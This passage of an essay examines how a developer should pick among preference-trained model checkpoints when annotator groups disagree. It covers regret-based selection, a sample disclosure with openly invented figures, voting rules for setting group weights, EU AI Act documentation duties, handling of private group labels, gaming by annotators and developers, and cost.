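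A developer who stops training early will tend to report less regret than one who keeps training. If training had stopped at step 3,000, the best known minority fit would have been 66%, so the minority's regret would have appeared to be 8 points under B and zero under C.

### A half-page disclosure

For this hypothetical model, the published statement could read as follows. The fresh test results are also invented.

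> The company saved four checkpoints and released checkpoint C. The validation data came from 90 majority and 10 minority annotators, who made 20 comparisons each and contributed no training data. The company chose this division because minority users had complained about earlier models, and it did not examine others, such as age. Before training, it decided to keep the checkpoint that agreed with the most comparisons, but to treat scores within one point of the best as tied and break ties by choosing the smallest maximum loss for either group. A group's loss is how many percentage points a checkpoint's fit falls below the best fit that any checkpoint gave that group. C's loss was 1 point for the majority and 3 for the minority, with actual fits of 75% and 66%. Weighting both groups equally would also have selected C. Choosing the checkpoint with the most comparisons right, or stopping when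 the overall score first fell, would have selected B, with losses of 0 for the majority and 11 for the minority. Choosing the best score for the worst-served group, or keeping the last checkpoint, would have selected D, with losses of 5 and 0. In a fresh test with 50 new majority and 25 new minority annotators, C matched 74% of majority comparisons and 65% of minority comparisons, with standard errors of two and three points. B matched 75% and 59%. The minority results come from few people, and the company does not know why the model fits the minority less well.

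The statement gives each group's actual fit as well, because a small loss doesn't mean that the model serves the group well.

The company should also decide in advance what to do if the fresh test goes badly. If it tried D on the same data whenever C did badly, that data would become another validation set.

### Who should set the weights

The developer knows the product and is responsible for it, but may have commercial reasons to favour its largest group of customers. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone a system affects. They suggest that a developer who can't ask all of these people consult a representative sample, as in a citizens' assembly, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone else.

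Affected people won't always favour the worst-served group. Forde and colleagues describe a survey in which participants chose the fairest of three imaginary models for detecting skin cancer. The first was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, the second for 90% and 92%, and the third for 86% of both. Participants overwhelmingly chose the first, which had the largest gap between women and men. It also has the smallest maximum regret, since it is only one point worse for women than the second model and is the best for men. Under maximin, the second model would be chosen. Forde and colleagues add that the second model might be the better choice for breast cancer, which is much more common in women. So the right weights depend on what people use the model for.

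A vote on the weights can reproduce the majority's advantage. Suppose 100 people vote on how much weight the minority should have. The 90 people in the majority say 10% and the ten in the minority say 60%. The average is 15%, which selects C. But people can shift an average toward their own view by exaggerating. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people give a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. By answering 0 instead, the third person lowers the average from 5 to 4. If everyone voting on the weights exaggerated, the majority would answer 0% and the minority 100%, and the average would be 10%, which selects B.

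Using the median gives voters no reason to exaggerate if they only want the result to be as close as possible to their own view. In this vote, though, the median is 10%, which also selects B. To avoid this, someone would have to give minority members extra votes, which means choosing weights before the vote on weights. Conitzer and colleagues consider it an open question whether the democratic norm of counting every voter equally should apply to AI feedback.

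The voting method can decide the outcome too. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three selection scores:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Micro-average | Macro-average | Worst-group score |
| 4 | Micro-average | Worst-group score | Macro-average |
| 9 | Macro-average | Worst-group score | Micro-average |
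| 4 | Worst-group score | Micro-average | Macro-average |
| 2 | Worst-group score | Macro-average | Micro-average |

Under a Borda count, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, the worst-group score wins with 25 points. Under instant runoff, the worst-group score drops out because it has the fewest first choices, and the micro-average then beats the macro-average 12 to 11. Head-to-head contests produce a cycle in which each option loses to one of the others. The ranked pairs method resolves the cycle by ignoring the narrowest result, and the macro-average wins.

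Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting principles vote instead of people. If each of the three scores ranks the four checkpoints, C wins the Borda count with 7 points to D's 6. But if the developer had saved two more checkpoints just after D that were nearly identical to it and slightly worse on every score, D would win by 12 points to 11. Halpern and colleagues warn about the same weakness when a model's sampled responses include many versions of one answer, and it can easily arise with neighbouring checkpoints. Head-to-head contests are safer here because C beats D on two of the three scores, however many near-copies of D there are.

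People may not need to agree on an exact weight. C is best for any minority weight between 11.1% and 57.1%, so a panel that can't decide between 20% and 40% could still agree on C. A developer could publish such ranges and ask a panel from each group which range is acceptable.

### What EU law asks developers to document

The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, which Annex III of the Act lists, and safety components of certain products, such as medical devices, which Annex I covers. Four items in the European Commission's *Annex IV* text bear on model selection:

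- the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, including those about the people or groups on whom the system will be used, and what the system is designed to optimise for;
- decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems;
- the validation and testing procedures, with the data, the metrics (including those for potentially discriminatory impacts) and signed, dated test reports;
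- the system's accuracy for specific groups, and why the performance metrics are appropriate.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, can use a simplified form.

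Annex IV doesn't mention checkpoints. A validation criterion is plausibly a key design choice, and a developer who recorded how well the model fit each group would have much of the required information. But the list doesn't explicitly require the results of rejected candidates. The item on trade-offs also covers only solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements, so a developer could argue that it doesn't extend to a choice between two groups' tastes.

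A general chat assistant is usually not a high-risk system. The developer of the model behind it has lighter duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. The developer has to document the key design choices and their rationale, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the data used for training and validation. It has to document evaluation criteria and metrics only for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Annex XI doesn't require developers to report accuracy by group.

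According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and developers provide the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies that sign the code of practice from the European Commission (2025) also commit to keeping the documentation up to date. The code's documentation form, in a copy published by Dastra, includes a sample description of a model trained on human preferences "for 10 epochs". The sample omits why training stopped at ten and whether the developer kept the last checkpoint. The form has a separate field for the reasons behind key design decisions, where a developer could explain the selection rule.

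### Missing or private group labels

Many developers don't know which groups their annotators belong to, and some would rather not ask. They don't need this information for the whole training set. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it, so a developer could recruit a separate validation panel whose members agree to share theirs. People who decline may have different preferences from those who agree, and the developer can report them as a separate group.

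European law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. The European Union's 2026 amendments extended an exception for detecting and correcting bias from high-risk systems to other AI systems and models. A developer may use the exception only when processing sensitive data is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be sufficient. The developer must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. For systems that aren't high-risk, the exception covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It probably doesn't cover a model that matches one group's taste in prose less often than another's.

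The deletion rule also conflicts with keeping individual labels so that outsiders can check the choice later. Publishing those labels would be risky anyway, because the classifiers in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* could nearly always tell four annotators apart using 50 annotations. A developer can publish each group's results and let an auditor examine the individual labels before they are deleted.

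### Gaming

Annotators can open several accounts to gain influence, even though choosing between two responses doesn't let them exaggerate how strongly they prefer one. Conitzer and colleagues mention *false-name-proofness*, the property that nobody gains by taking part more than once under different names. Giving each account equal weight doesn't achieve this, so the developer has to verify identities, which makes the privacy problem worse. Annotators could also lie about which group they belong to in order to gain influence. If two groups have equal weight and the minority supplies 10% of the comparisons, each minority comparison counts nine times as much as a majority one. The developer should therefore establish group membership before annotators know how it affects their influence.

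Developers can also game the procedure by choosing groups that make their decision look good or omitting checkpoints that make it look bad. If the company in the example omitted D, the minority's reported loss under C would fall from three points to zero. This would be easier to detect if developers registered the groups, the rule and the checkpoint-saving schedule with an outside body before training.

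### Cost

Recording group fit takes little compute. DPO training on a comparison takes roughly four times as much compute as scoring it, because training also requires computing gradients and running the reference model. If the model trains once on 20,000 comparisons, scoring four checkpoints on 2,000 validation comparisons adds about 10% to the training compute. Scoring many more checkpoints would raise that percentage, but the developer could score most of them on a smaller sample.

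Training past the stopping point takes more compute. In the example, continuing from step 3,000 to step 4,000 makes the run a third longer. Doing this once doesn't establish where to stop every later model, because *mSFT* found that the best stopping points shift when the data mixture changes.

The fresh test in the sample statement would take annotators 50 hours, at two minutes for each of its 1,500 comparisons. Finding enough annotators from small groups is probably harder than paying them, especially if the developer wants to report on a dozen groups.

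### Disclosure that changes nothing

A company could publish every figure in the sample statement and still release B. Accountability also requires somebody who can act on the information. Under the amended AI Act, national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can get documentation on high-risk systems through the market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI products. No equivalent body is responsible for how well an assistant fits different groups' preferences.

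A developer could instead bind itself, for example by promising that if any group loses more than five points under the chosen model, it will either retrain or offer that group a second model. Choosing B would trigger this promise, but choosing C would not. The developer has to set the threshold, like the groups and the tie band, before anyone sees the results.

No published study appears to have tested whether this kind of disclosure changes which models developers release. The procedure could still affect the decision before the developer discloses anything, because it requires the developer to look at how well a model fits the minority's preferences.
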